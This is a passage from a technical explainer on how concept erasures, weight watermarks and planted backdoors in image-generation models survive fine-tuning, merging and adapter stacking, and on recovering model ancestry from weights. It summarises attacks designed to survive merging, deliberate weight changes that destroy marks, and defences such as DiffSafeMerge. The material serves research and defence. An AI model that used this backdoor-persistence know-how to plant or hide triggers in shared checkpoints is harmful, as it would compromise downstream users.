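Deliberate restoration is weaker evidence that a concept survived removal, because the training pictures show the concept. A model that had completely lost Van Gogh's style could learn it again from examples, just as DreamBooth teaches a model a new dog. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) argues that UCE and ESD suppress concepts without eliminating them, because the concepts are easy to restore. The celebrity results support this for ESD, but the case for UCE is less certain because ordinary fine-tuning hardly affected it. UCE may have blocked the link from a name to a face so firmly that only training aimed at the face restores it.

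Methods that remove a concept more thoroughly tend to do more damage to other concepts. When Li, Liu and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD, the styles of five other painters were missing from 37% of the pictures that should have shown them, compared with 6% before the edit. UCE reduced that figure to 13%, but it suppressed Van Gogh's style in fewer than half of the pictures. SAeUron suppressed his style in every picture, but it also lost all five everyday objects that the researchers meant to keep, including apples and dogs.

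A fairer test of removal would include a model that never had the concept because its developers left the relevant pictures out of the training data. Researchers could train that model and the erased model on the same new examples. If the erased model learned the concept much faster, some of the old knowledge must have remained. If both took equally long, the erasure had probably removed that knowledge.

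## Do signals planted in the weights survive fine-tuning?

Developers who add a watermark, like those who erase a concept, want the change to survive other people's fine-tuning. A watermark in the weights is a signal that a model puts into every picture, or produces in response to a secret input, so that its developer can recognise the model and its descendants. Some watermarks disappear within a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning, while others are almost intact after 2,000.

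Watermarks are better evidence than backdoors of how long planted behaviour lasts, because developers announce their watermarks and measure how well they can still detect them. In both cases, someone has trained the model to do something that users don't ask for in ordinary prompts, and the next person to fine-tune it usually doesn't know about the planted behaviour.

The usual method in industry is instead to add the signal to each picture after the model has finished it. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* that this barely protects an open-weight model, since users can delete the line of code that adds the signal.

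### In the denoiser or in the decoder

Rebuffi and colleagues' method, DistSeal, can put the same kind of mark in either the denoiser or the image decoder. They first train two helper networks. One adds a 64-bit message to a latent, and the other, the extractor, reads the message from the finished picture:

marked latent = latent + strength × pattern

The pattern depends on both the message and the latent. The extractor trains on cropped, compressed and recoloured pictures so that it learns to cope with ordinary editing.

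They then build the mark into either the denoiser or the decoder. They fine-tune the denoiser on marked latents for 100,000 steps so that it produces marked latents itself. For the decoder, they train it for 10,000 steps to turn an unmarked latent into the picture that the original decoder would have made from the marked version. Either way, every picture carries the message without any extra code. The extractor read 99.5% of the bits correctly from the marked denoiser's pictures and 99.99% from the marked decoder's.

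Fine-tuning the denoiser doesn't change the decoder's weights. The training software never turns a latent back into a picture, so the decoder doesn't affect the loss and gets no gradient. The decoder's share of each Δ is therefore zero, however many people fine-tune the denoiser in turn. The decoder still adds the message, though the extractor might recover it less reliably from pictures in a very different style.

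Anyone can remove a decoder mark by replacing the decoder, and hobbyists' merging tools can build a different one into a checkpoint. Rebuffi and colleagues recommend marking the denoiser if an unmarked decoder for the same latents is already public, as it is for Stable Diffusion, and marking the decoder if people will update the denoiser often.

A decoder mark can also mislead readers about a model's ancestry. The SweetTooth merge takes its decoder unchanged from CopyCat, but 58% of its denoiser comes from three other models. If CopyCat's decoder carried a mark, every SweetTooth picture would carry it, and nothing in the pictures would point to the other three models.

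### How a mark in the denoiser fades

Rebuffi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes a mark from the denoiser by training LoRA adapters on 50 unmarked photographs from a single ImageNet category. They used a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, which builds a picture from a sequence of codes instead of removing noise. The table gives bit accuracy, the fraction of the 64 bits that the extractor read correctly. Guessing would give 0.5.

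| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 2,500 steps, learning rate 0.00001 | After 2,500 steps, learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.995 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Autoregressive | 0.949 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The paper prints the results after fine-tuning with percent signs, as in "0.82%", but they are fractions, so 0.82 means 82%. A true accuracy of 0.82% would mean the extractor got nearly every bit wrong, which is as unlikely by chance as getting nearly every bit right.

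Neither learning rate completely removed the mark from the diffusion model. An accuracy of 0.82 means that about 52 of the 64 bits were read correctly, and random guessing would do that well only about once in 4 million attempts. An accuracy of 0.70 means about 45 correct bits, which guessing would reach about once in 1,300 attempts. One picture with that accuracy is too weak to prove anything, since a developer who scanned a million unrelated pictures would get hundreds of false matches. With many pictures from the same suspect model, the developer might still recognise the mark. These odds assume that each bit read from an unmarked picture is a coin toss, so the developer would have to check the extractor on unmarked models first.

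This kind of mark fades because the new training pictures don't have it. The model makes a small error each time it adds the mark, and each training step reduces that error. A higher learning rate makes the steps larger. Because the mark appears in every picture the model makes, it is like a weight whose input is always 1, unlike the rare word's weight in the two-weight example, whose input was always zero.

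The mark was much more durable in an earlier experiment. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, trained small diffusion models from scratch on pictures that all contained the same 64-bit string. Bit accuracy was 0.999 before fine-tuning on 100,000 unmarked pictures and between 0.987 and 0.998 afterwards. One possible reason is that the models had processed at least 200 million marked pictures in training, 2,000 times as many as the unmarked ones. But the models made pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the marks and training settings also differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the cause.

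Both studies found that the message appears as the denoiser fills in detail. In Zhao and colleagues' face model, bit accuracy was 0.65 after 3 of the 18 denoising steps and 0.995 after 8. When Rebuffi and colleagues used an unmarked model for most of the denoising and the marked one for only the last few steps, the extractor could still read most of the message. Fine-tuning that changes the texture of pictures may therefore damage such a mark more than fine-tuning that changes their subject or layout, though neither study tested this.

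In a chain of models, several developers might each want to add a mark. Rebuffi and colleagues used four other watermarking methods to add a second mark to pictures that already carried a message from the diffusion model's denoiser. The accuracy of reading the first message fell by about one point on unedited pictures, and by seven to eight points averaged over various kinds of editing. The second mark was added to the pictures and not to the weights, so the test doesn't show what happens when one developer trains a new mark into a model that already has one.

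### Marks that appear only with a trigger

Zhao and colleagues also marked Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a different way, so that it draws a chosen picture, such as a toy or a QR code, when the prompt is a particular rare string, and behaves normally otherwise. A backdoor behaves the same way, but here the owner uses it to prove that a model is theirs.

After the researchers fine-tuned the marked model with DreamBooth, it still drew the chosen pictures, though the colours and small details changed. They concluded that the mark was robust to further fine-tuning, but their evidence was a few sample pictures, with no count of how often the trigger worked.

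Three years later, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Cert-LAS* how well the same mark, which they call WatermarkDM, survives fine-tuning. They set the detection threshold so that an unmarked model would pass only once in a million times. The marked model passed 87.9% of the time before fine-tuning, 82.3% after 200 steps of DreamBooth, and 20.9% after 1,000 steps.

The two results are compatible because the detector compares the structure of the generated picture with that of the original watermark picture, so a toy with altered details could fail the test and still be recognisable to a person. A strict test is appropriate for an owner who needs proof, but its detection rate would understate the risk from a backdoor that draws offensive pictures, since a slightly altered picture would be just as bad.

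Some trigger marks fade more slowly. Qi and colleagues put another one, SleeperMark, through the same fine-tuning. When someone uses its trigger, the model hides a message in an otherwise normal picture. Detection started at 0.998 and never fell below 0.984, even after 2,000 steps of training on all the weights. SleeperMark's developers had designed it to withstand fine-tuning, while Zhao and colleagues had listed sensitivity to customised fine-tuning as a problem for future research.

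In 2026 studies of image models with planted backdoors, fine-tuning on clean data weakened the backdoors but often left them active. In one of these studies, the backdoors survived adapter training better than full fine-tuning.

### Why some fine-tuning does more damage

The pictures used for fine-tuning can matter as much as the number of steps. Qi and colleagues trained all the denoiser's weights on four collections and recorded how often they could still detect WatermarkDM:

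| New pictures | 400 steps | 800 steps | 1,200 steps | 1,600 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | 0.716 | 0.432 | 0.179 | 0 | 0 |
| Landscapes | 0.667 | 0.589 | 0.344 | 0.155 | 0 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.137 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Art | 0.105 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 400 steps, the mark was nearly seven times as detectable in the model trained on cartoons as in the one trained on art. The paper's text says the mark had failed entirely after 400 steps on celebrity faces, but its table shows that it failed between 400 and 800 steps.

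None of these collections was related to the trigger, so if the denoiser kept the mark in weights used for nothing else, as in the two-weight example, all four rows would stay close to the starting value. They don't, probably because drawing a specific picture takes many weights, most of which the model also uses for ordinary prompts. Collections that rely on more of those weights would then damage the mark faster. This fits the table, but the collections also differ in many other ways, such as their captions and variety.

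The mark fades faster when the adapter is larger. After 200 steps of LoRA training on Naruto pictures, detection was 0.687 with a rank of 20 and 0.451 with a rank of 640. A larger rank allows more kinds of change to each matrix, and some of those changes interfere with the mark. After 2,000 steps, detection was zero at every rank tested, so a small adapter only delayed the loss.

If a mark is lost through fine-tuning with an adapter, however, a user can fully restore it by detaching the adapter. A published checkpoint loses the mark permanently only if someone fuses the adapter into it.

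Where a mark sits in the denoiser probably matters too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on six collections, including faces, cartoons and landscapes, and ranked its layers by how much their weights changed. The rankings were similar for all six. Many of the layers that changed most were normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers, and some cross-attention matrices also ranked near the top. The layers that supply the current noise level were among those that changed least. A mark that depends on the layers that change most is therefore exposed to fine-tuning on almost any subject.

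Some marks respond to an input that no prompt can produce. *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed one for models that take no prompts. To reveal the mark, the owner blends a secret image into the noisy picture at every denoising step, and the model then produces the watermark pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning never includes that blend, but the model uses the same weights with and without it, so fine-tuning could still affect the mark indirectly, as it did with WatermarkDM.

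### A mark with a mathematical guarantee

Qi and colleagues' own method, Cert-LAS, marks a model without using a trigger, and comes with a proof that the mark survives certain changes to the weights. The owner keeps a private, unmarked copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and uses it to classify pictures as cats or dogs, by the same method as Laria and colleagues' labelling test. The owner then trains the public copy to make cat pictures that the private copy rates as 55% dog and 45% cat, though they still look like cats to a person.

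To test a suspect model, the owner or a trusted authority prompts it for images of cats and counts how often the private classifier mislabels them. The rate was 12.5% for unmarked Stable Diffusion and 100% for the marked version. The tester repeats the count many times, adding different random noise to the model's weights each time, and averages the results. The owner also adds noise while training the mark into the model, especially to the layers that fine-tuning changes most, so that the mark doesn't depend on exact weight values.

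The averaging makes the proof possible. If the marked model passes with enough to spare, the test will also succeed after any sufficiently small change to its weights, including the most damaging change an attacker could find. The proof measures the size of a change relative to the added noise:

size = √(‖δ₁‖²/σ₁² + ‖δ₂‖²/σ₂² + … )

Here δ₁ is the change to the denoiser's first layer, σ₁ is the noise level for that layer, and so on for the later layers. The certified radius, the largest size covered, was 1.48 at the standard noise setting and 1.68 when Qi and colleagues used 20% more noise.

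The guarantee covers only very small changes to the weights. The standard noise level averages about 0.01 per weight. If it were exactly 0.01 everywhere, a radius of 1.48 would allow a total change of 0.0148, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over the denoiser's 860 million weights, that is about 0.0000005 per weight. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the first step of an optimiser such as AdamW typically changes each weight by about 0.00001, about 20 times as much. The guarantee therefore almost certainly doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of the whole denoiser.

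The mark survived ordinary fine-tuning in experiments. Detection never fell below 0.987, or 0.991 with noise added during the test, after up to 2,000 steps on the four collections in the table above and after LoRA, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion training. But none of the new collections consisted of cat photographs, which would probably overlap most with a mark that depends on the word "cat".

Qi and colleagues also tried to destroy each mark on purpose, by changing the weights in whatever direction harmed it most. They limited the total size of the change to one of four values:

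| Mark | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WatermarkDM | 0.781 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SleeperMark | 0.999 | 0.861 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Cert-LAS, tested without added noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cert-LAS, tested with added noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.965 |

Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps barely affected the Cert-LAS mark, but without added noise, the smallest deliberate change made it undetectable. With SleeperMark, a deliberate change of 0.0003 did noticeable damage, while a random change had to reach 0.009, thirty times as much. The direction of a change can evidently matter far more than its size. Surviving hobbyists' fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a mark would withstand someone trying to remove it.

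Adding noise during the test made Cert-LAS much harder to defeat, but the 0.965 in the last column comes from the more lenient of two measures. The stricter one requires the classifier to choose the wrong label, not just lean towards it. By that measure, verification succeeded about 67% of the time after the largest deliberate change.

Many of the copies on Hugging Face are quantised, so a useful mark has to survive quantisation too. The Cert-LAS test succeeded every time after moderate quantisation and moderate pruning, which removes parts of the network. Cutting the weights to 4 bits each made the test much less reliable, but it also badly damaged picture quality.

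The test works only with the private classifier that the owner used to plant the mark. When Qi and colleagues substituted other classifiers, the test failed. DistSeal likewise needs its extractor, and WatermarkDM needs its trigger. A stranger who downloads a marked descendant has none of these, and the model's pictures look normal, so the mark can help the owner identify the model without alerting the stranger to it.

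Researchers know what signals to look for because they planted them. Someone who uploads a backdoored checkpoint also knows what they planted, but has no reason to publish the trigger. Laboratory survival rates describe only what happens to a backdoor after someone has planted it, so nobody can work out from them how many of the checkpoints on Hugging Face and Civitai contain one.

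## What happens to hidden behaviour when models are merged?

Merging two checkpoints can remove a backdoor that nobody knew about, or pass it on at full strength. Averaging halves a compromised parent's weight difference, but the behaviour may not shrink in proportion, as in the earlier example of a unit with a threshold. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, measured both outcomes in image models and proposed a safer way to merge.

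### Fourteen merges with compromised parents

The setting is a service that merges checkpoints uploaded by strangers. The curator has both parent checkpoints, a trusted copy of their common ancestor and a few clean pictures, but doesn't know which parent is compromised, if either is, or what the trigger does.

The models are small and take no prompts. Some draw animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, and others draw faces like those in CelebA-HQ. A trigger pattern in the starting noise makes a compromised model draw one fixed picture, either a hat or a cat. Each merge averaged two parent models equally. One parent always had the hat backdoor, while the other was clean in half of the merges and had the cat backdoor in the rest. A picture counted as a match if its mean squared error from the hat or cat was below 0.05.

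Plain merging left no matches in 10 of the 14 cases. In three cases the attack success rate was between 48% and 100%, and in one it was 0.2%, or about two pictures in 1,024.

These proportions depend heavily on which attacks were tested. All three high rates came from the four cases that used BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging. The other three attacks were not designed to survive it, and averaging removed them in nine of ten cases and nearly removed them in the tenth. So averaging gives little protection against an attacker who expects the model to be merged.

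The surviving backdoors were not always well hidden. Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of ordinary, untriggered pictures with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better. An average of two clean CIFAR-10 parents scored 50. This table gives the attack success rate, followed by the FID, for the four merges in which plain averaging left some of the backdoor:

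| Merge | Plain average | Average, then fine-tuned on clean pictures | New model trained to imitate both parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, CIFAR-10, one compromised parent | 100%, 429 | 0.2%, 54 | 99.5%, 62 |
| BadMerging, CIFAR-10, two compromised parents | 100%, 434 | 92.2%, 54 | 99.0%, 62 |
| BadMerging, faces, two compromised parents | 48.0%, 141 | 14.1%, 81 | 0%, 235 |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10, two compromised parents | 0.2%, 49 | 0%, 62 | 0%, 47 |

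With scores above 400, the first two merges must have produced very poor pictures, and a curator would probably have rejected the merges after looking at a few. Someone might instead try to repair such a merge by fine-tuning it. In the second row, fine-tuning restored the picture quality but left the backdoor working 92% of the time, so the repair made the model more dangerous.

Models can also be combined by keeping both parents and blending their noise estimates at each denoising step. When only one parent was compromised, this left no matches in any of the seven cases. When both parents were compromised, the hat or the cat still appeared in all seven, at rates from 54% to 100%, including four cases where plain averaging had removed it. The protection seems to come from averaging the weights, and other ways of combining models may not provide it.

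Results on language models are similarly mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which merging diluted backdoors and others in which it passed them on.

### Shrinking the suspicious parts

The defence, DiffSafeMerge, tries to find the parts of each parent that behave suspiciously and reduce their share of the merge. It starts from the plain average, in which each parent has a share of ½. The software divides the denoiser into blocks of layers and then works through these steps:

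1. It makes a copy of the merge that lacks one parent's contribution to one block.
2. It gives the full merge and the copy the same noisy pictures, first clean and then slightly disturbed by extra noise, a patch, an overlay or a texture. The difference between the two models' noise estimates is the block's effect.
3. It repeats the comparison with the parents mixed 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25, and at three noise levels.
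4. It gives the block a high suspicion score if the disturbance greatly changes the block's effect, and changes it in a similar direction at different mixing ratios. It lowers the score if the merge needs the block to draw clean pictures.
5. It shrinks the suspicious contributions, and the ancestor's weights fill the gap.
6. It tries several strengths of shrinkage and keeps the strongest one that raises the loss on clean pictures by no more than 2%.

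Suppose removing a block changes one number in the noise estimate by 1 on a clean picture and by 5 on a disturbed one. The disturbance adds 4 to the block's effect, so the amplification score is ln(1 + 4²/1²), or about 2.8. A block whose effect is 1 in both cases scores 0.

The score is based on the hypothesis that a backdoor responds strongly to unusual input, and in much the same way however the parent models are mixed. The software can therefore look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but a harmless block could also react strongly to a strange texture.

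For the shrinkage, let a be the block's suspicion from 0 to 1 and η the chosen strength. The parent's share of that block changes from ½ to:

½ × (1 − ηa)

At full strength, a block with a suspicion of 0.8 keeps a share of 0.1. The 0.4 it loses isn't added to the share of the other parent, which may also be compromised. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the shares to add up to 1, the backdoor came back at 100% in their test case.

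### How well the defence worked

With the defence, no triggered picture matched the hat or the cat in any of the 14 cases, over three random seeds. For each trigger, there were 0 matches in 3,072 pictures on CIFAR-10 and 0 in 768 on faces. The 95% confidence intervals extend to 0.125% for CIFAR-10 and 0.498% for faces, so a trigger that works once in a thousand attempts could have gone undetected.

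The trigger may also have affected the output even when the count was zero. In all 24 measurements with the hat trigger on CIFAR-10, the average error from the hat picture was 0.2406, whichever attack and seed were used. Varied pictures would normally give slightly different averages, so the defended models may have drawn nearly the same picture every time, perhaps a blank one. A clean model might react to the trigger in the same way, so this needn't be a remnant of the backdoor.

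The effect on picture quality varied. These are the FID scores for the first seed:

| Attack and number of compromised parents | CIFAR-10, plain merge | CIFAR-10, with defence | Faces, plain merge | Faces, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, one | 429.4 | 50.1 | 165.7 | 187.9 |
| BadMerging, two | 434.3 | 59.8 | 141.4 | 141.7 |
| BadDiffusion, one | 48.7 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 63.8 |
| BadDiffusion, two | 48.6 | 50.0 | 82.2 | 77.6 |
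| UIBDiffusion, one | 46.3 | 49.7 | not tested | not tested |
| UIBDiffusion, two | 45.8 | 46.6 | not tested | not tested |
| VillanDiffusion, one | 47.0 | 47.1 | 248.4 | 339.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, two | 48.9 | 46.9 | 186.0 | 186.6 |

On CIFAR-10 the defence reduced picture quality only slightly, and it made the two ruined merges usable. The worst result was for merged face models with one VillanDiffusion parent, where plain merging had already removed the backdoor and the defence made poor pictures much worse. The 2% limit didn't prevent this. It applies to the denoising loss, which the software estimated from only four face pictures, and quality can evidently fall a lot when that loss rises only a little.

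The defence's 14 successes out of 14 are weaker evidence than they appear, because in ten cases there was no backdoor left to remove. Three cases had high survival rates, and Zhang and colleagues had tuned the method's settings on two of them, the CIFAR-10 merges with BadMerging. The 48% case is therefore the only serious backdoor on which they tested the method without also tuning it.

It's also unclear whether the suspicion scores matter. On one of the tuned cases, the researchers tried simpler remedies:

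| Remedy | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiffSafeMerge | 0% | 57.1 |
| Shrinking every block equally | 0% | 51.7 |
| Shrinking blocks chosen at random (three trials) | 0% | 56.0 to 94.6 |
| Using the ancestor alone | 0% | 52.4 |

Shrinking everything equally worked just as well and gave slightly better pictures. The scores would still be useful if they helped the merge keep more of what the parents had learned, but FID can't show this here because the ancestor already draws CIFAR-10 pictures well. A merge that discards everything new still gets a good score. A better test would give each parent a useful skill, such as a new style, and check whether the merge keeps it.

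The method was sensitive to its settings in the same case. It normally uses eight clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and it also worked with four, but with sixteen the backdoor survived at 100%. Shrinking at half strength also left the backdoor at 100%, while three-quarters strength reduced it to 0.7%. You would expect such an abrupt drop from a behaviour with a threshold. The method still prevented every match when an attacker trained a backdoor specifically to get a low suspicion score, though the researchers tried this only on CIFAR-10 with one compromised parent.

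Unlike these, hobbyists' merges usually involve text-to-image models, often with many parents. Nobody has shown that the scores work on backdoors triggered by a word. The defence also needs a trusted ancestor, and anything hidden in that ancestor, such as a memorised photograph, remains, because the defence pulls suspicious blocks towards the ancestor. Computing time is another obstacle. The tests took an average of 16 minutes of processor time per merge, with small models and two parents. By the paper's formula, a merge of fourteen models, the number that went into Hyphoria, would need roughly 90 to 100 times as many model evaluations, each slower on a larger model.

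### Memorised pictures and unwanted parents

Averaging can also reduce copying of training pictures. In *Diffusion Soup*, Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) split a collection of Pokémon drawings in two and fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each half. Both models reproduced some of the drawings, but the averaged model's pictures were further from the originals.

They explain this with a comparison of two kinds of average. If the weight differences are small, the merged model makes a picture with a probability roughly proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities in the two parents:

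p ∝ √(p₁ × p₂)

If one model has memorised a drawing and makes it once in 100 attempts, and the other would make it once in a million, the geometric mean of the two probabilities is one in 10,000, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The ordinary mean, which corresponds to training one model on both halves, is about one in 200.

This works only if one parent hasn't memorised the drawing. If both reproduce it once in 100 attempts, so does the average. Two descendants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 may both have inherited memorised photographs from it, and merging them wouldn't prevent the result from reproducing those photographs. The experiment covered only pictures learned in fine-tuning, and it measured average similarity to the originals without trying to extract copies.

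Biggs and colleagues also show how to take a parent back out of an average. If W is the unwanted parent and k its share, the merge without it is:

(M − kW) / (1 − k)

If SweetPoison were compromised, for example, someone could use this formula to remove its 12% from SweetTooth's denoiser, and CopyCat's share would rise from 42% to about 48%. They would need the exact SweetPoison file and the merge recipe, which SweetTooth's author published. If someone had fine-tuned the merge since, the subtraction wouldn't undo whatever that training had built on SweetPoison's weights. Biggs and colleagues tested removal on a merge of nine models and found that picture quality barely fell, but they didn't test whether removing a model also removes its backdoor.

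### Loading several adapters at once

People who load several LoRA adapters together are also merging, although they may never save the result. The software adds all the adapters' corrections to the same matrices. Each adapter can run at full strength, so this doesn't have to dilute their effects as averaging does, but the corrections can interfere with each other. If one adapter is meant to raise a signal by 3 and another to lower it by 2, the sum raises it by 1, and neither has its intended effect.

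Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SDO*, measured this with adapters for five characters. When they loaded two adapters, the faces had an average similarity of 0.61 to the reference pictures on FLUX.1-dev and 0.50 on SDXL. With all five, the figures fell to 0.48 and 0.37, and only three of the five characters were still recognisable. The adapters caused part of this decline. When Wang and colleagues altered them to reduce the overlap between their corrections, similarity with all five on FLUX rose to 0.66 for the same prompts and starting noise. The prompt may also have contributed, because a scene with five people is harder to draw than one with two.

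Adapters that strangers train separately tend to overlap. In *LILAC*, Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues (2026) found an average overlap of 0.106 between adapters for different people, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.020 for random ones. But overlap can't fully explain why merging adapters loses people's identities. The researchers also trained adapters for Qwen-Image-Edit under a constraint that prevented overlap, and merging three of these lost identities at least as badly as merging ordinary adapters did. In one test, the share of recognised faces fell from 93% to zero. That exaggerates the damage, because the average similarity was 0.29, just below the recognition cutoff of 0.32, but the merged model was still drawing plausible faces that belonged to nobody.

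Instead of adding the corrections together, users can reduce the interference by switching to a different adapter every few denoising steps, or by running each adapter separately and averaging the noise estimates. *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (2024) reports that the advantage of switching over adding grew as the number of adapters rose from two to five. In *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (2026), Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou combined one character with adapters for clothing, objects, backgrounds and styles on a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The character's similarity score was 55.1 when its adapter was used alone. With five adapters, the score was 50.9 under simple switching and 52.7 when the adapters most relevant to the prompt were given more steps.

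*LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports little harmful interference among 20 language-model adapters, but its system gives almost no weight to adapters that are irrelevant to a given input. Image software normally applies every loaded adapter at the strength the user set.

Users can usually see ordinary interference, because they asked for a particular face and got a different one. Deliberate combinations can be harder to spot. *LoRango* (September 2026) found that two adapters can each look harmless alone but change the output when someone loads them together.

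### The cost of checking pairs

A site can't rely on checking each adapter separately to catch such combinations. A set of n adapters forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 adapters form 49,995,000 pairs.

Lupaşcu and colleagues report that generating one picture takes 32.9 seconds on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. At that speed, one picture from each of the 10,000 adapters would take just under four days, and one from each pair would take about 52 years. Even at one second per picture, the pairs would take 19 months. There are also about 167 billion possible groups of three. One picture is a very weak test, because it covers only one prompt.

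Only adapters for the same base model need to be checked together, but even one collection can contain many pairs. The 1,503 style adapters for Krea 2 form 1,128,753 pairs, which would take about 14 months to check on one H200 at 32.9 seconds per pair.

The task is much smaller for an individual user. Someone with ten adapters has 45 pairs, and generating one picture for each pair would take about 25 minutes. They could also test only the combinations they use, by generating pictures with each adapter alone and then with both, using the same prompt and starting noise, and comparing the results.

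That comparison requires separate adapter files. If an adapter has already been fused into the checkpoint, as several were in Ars Divina, a user who loads another one unknowingly tests the two together.

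## Can a model's ancestry be recovered from its weights?

Someone who doubts a checkpoint's description can compare its weights with those of other published models. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a model stays much closer to its relatives than to unrelated models, and software can often find those relatives without the model card. Working out which relative came first is harder, and researchers have hardly begun to test this on merges of image generators.

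### Why relatives stay close

At a learning rate of 0.00001, even 1,000 AdamW steps that all pushed a weight in the same direction would move it by only about 0.01.

Two models trained from scratch start with different random weights and end up with very different weights, even if they learn from the same pictures. One reason is that equivalent units in a network's hidden layers can appear in a different order. Horwitz and colleagues note in their paper on mapping Hugging Face that reordering the units changes the weights but not what the network computes. A fine-tuned model generally keeps its parent's order, so each of its weights has a clear counterpart in the parent.

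A short distance between two models' weights suggests that they are related, but it doesn't show which came first, because distance is the same in both directions. To determine the order, researchers need either a statistic that changes in a predictable direction during training or a third model for comparison.

### Assembling a family tree

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, introduced the task of reconstructing whole family trees from weights alone. Their method, MoTHer, sorts models into families by distance and then draws a tree for each family. For fully fine-tuned models u and v with L layers, the distance is an average over the layers:

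distance = (‖u₁ − v₁‖ + ‖u₂ − v₂‖ + … + ‖u_L − v_L‖) / L

In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models.

LoRA adapters leave a more specific trace. A model with a rank-8 adapter merged into its weights differs from its parent by a matrix of rank at most 8, and two models with different rank-8 adapters on the same base differ by a matrix of rank at most 16. For these models, MoTHer uses the rank of the weight difference as the distance between two models.

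To find the direction, MoTHer uses kurtosis, which is high when a few weights lie far from the rest:

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the average weight in the layer, and E is an average over the layer. Four weights of 1 and four of −1 have a kurtosis of 1. Changing one 1 to 5 and one −1 to −5 raises it to 3.2. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during broad, general training and falls during fine-tuning on a narrow task. Among fine-tuned relatives, the model with the highest kurtosis is therefore probably the oldest. The rule reverses for broad training, so the user has to tell the software which kind of training each model had.

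Suppose A, B and C are fine-tuned models from one family, with these invented figures:

- The distances are 2 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 4 between A and C.
- The kurtosis is 9.0 for A, 8.5 for B and 8.1 for C.

Each possible link from parent to child costs the distance between the two models. If the supposed parent has the lower kurtosis, MoTHer adds a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance, or 0.9 here. It then looks for the cheapest tree. There are nine possible trees for three models, and these are the four cheapest:

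| Tree | Cost |
|---|---|
| A → B → C | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| B → A and B → C | 2.9 + 3 = 5.9 |
| A → B and A → C | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| C → B → A | 3.9 + 2.9 = 6.8 |

MoTHer would select the first. If B's kurtosis were 9.2, the penalty would fall on the link from A to B instead, and B would become the root of the tree, with a total score of 5. The software would then identify a different ancestor even though the distances were the same.

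Most of the tests used vision transformers, which recognise images but don't generate them. Horwitz and colleagues counted a link as correct only if it joined the right models in the right direction. Accuracy was 100% for models with LoRA adapters of varying rank, 96% for adapters of equal rank and 94% for full fine-tuning. For a mixture of adapters and full fine-tuning, the paper reports 90% in its text and 83% in its results table. Accuracy was 79% for the largest tree, which had 121 models and four generations below the root.

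The one test on image generators covered Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5. MoTHer got three of the four links right, but identified version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 when the two are siblings. The researchers had set MoTHer to treat these versions as the products of broad training. Someone examining an undocumented anime checkpoint might not know which setting to use.

Comparing weights is much faster than generating pictures. Calculating the distances between 10,000 simulated vision transformers took 35 seconds on a graphics processor, and the software needs only one layer of each model to sort them into families. Image generators have more weights, and someone would have to download all the models first.

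### Using a third model to find the direction

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with models already known to belong to one family. They infer which of two models is the parent from the angles between weight changes, using a third as a "witness".

Imagine a parent with only two weights, both 0. One child has the weights (1, 0) and its sibling has (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the first child, moving to either the parent or the sibling means undoing the child's own change, so those two directions are partly similar and their cosine is 0.71. The model that gives the lower cosine is probably the parent.

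In general, the two scores are:

score seen from the parent = ρ

score seen from the child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

Here ρ is the cosine between the child's change and the witness's change, and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The method is correct when ρ is less than λ/2. It can fail if the child has changed far less than the witness, or if both have changed in similar ways. For example, when λ and ρ are both 0.1, the child scores 0 and the parent scores 0.1, so the software wrongly labels the child as the parent.

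This happened with some of the language models in the study. Three supposedly separate descendants of Qwen2.5-0.5B had almost exactly the same weight changes, and the software got the direction wrong when it used one descendant as the witness for another.

The image models came from five families: Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Playground v2.5 and Lumina-Image 2.0. Each had one base model and four fine-tuned descendants. The language models came from 16 families with 176 checkpoints in all. Li and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one that compares the whole weight change and one that compares only its 16 strongest patterns in each matrix. They also retested earlier methods on the same models:

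| Method | Image models: base found | Image models: direction correct | Language models: base found | Language models: direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
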